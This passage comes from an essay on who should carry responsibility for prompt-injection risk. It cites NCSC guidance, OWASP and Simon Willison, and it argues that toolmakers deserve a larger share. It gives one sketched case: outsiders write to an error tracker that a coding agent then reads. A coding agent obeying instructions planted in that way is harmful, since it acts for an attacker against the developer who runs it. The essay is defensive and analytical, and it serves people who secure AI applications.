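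Official guidance puts most of the responsibility on whoever builds and runs the application. In his post for the NCSC, which follows a European standard for AI security (ETSI TS 104 223), David C asks organisations to train their developers, use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and watch for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining a payload. Those who own the risk must accept that some of it will remain. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk is also meant for people who develop and secure applications.

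Willison reaches a similar conclusion for individual users, saying that “LLM vendors are not going to save us” and that people who combine tools must avoid the trifecta themselves. He admits that the design research helps people who build applications but does little for those who connect ready-made tools.

For a feature like the shop's dashboard, the official view seems right, because only the shop knows which data its model reads and which tools it can use. The view is less convincing for a developer who connects a well-known error tracker to a well-known coding agent. That developer may never learn that outsiders can write to the tracker, and can't change how the connector labels its text. David C's own account of SQL injection supports giving toolmakers a larger share of the responsibility. Those attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. He attributes the decline partly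 to better defaults, and website owners usually get those from the makers of their tools.
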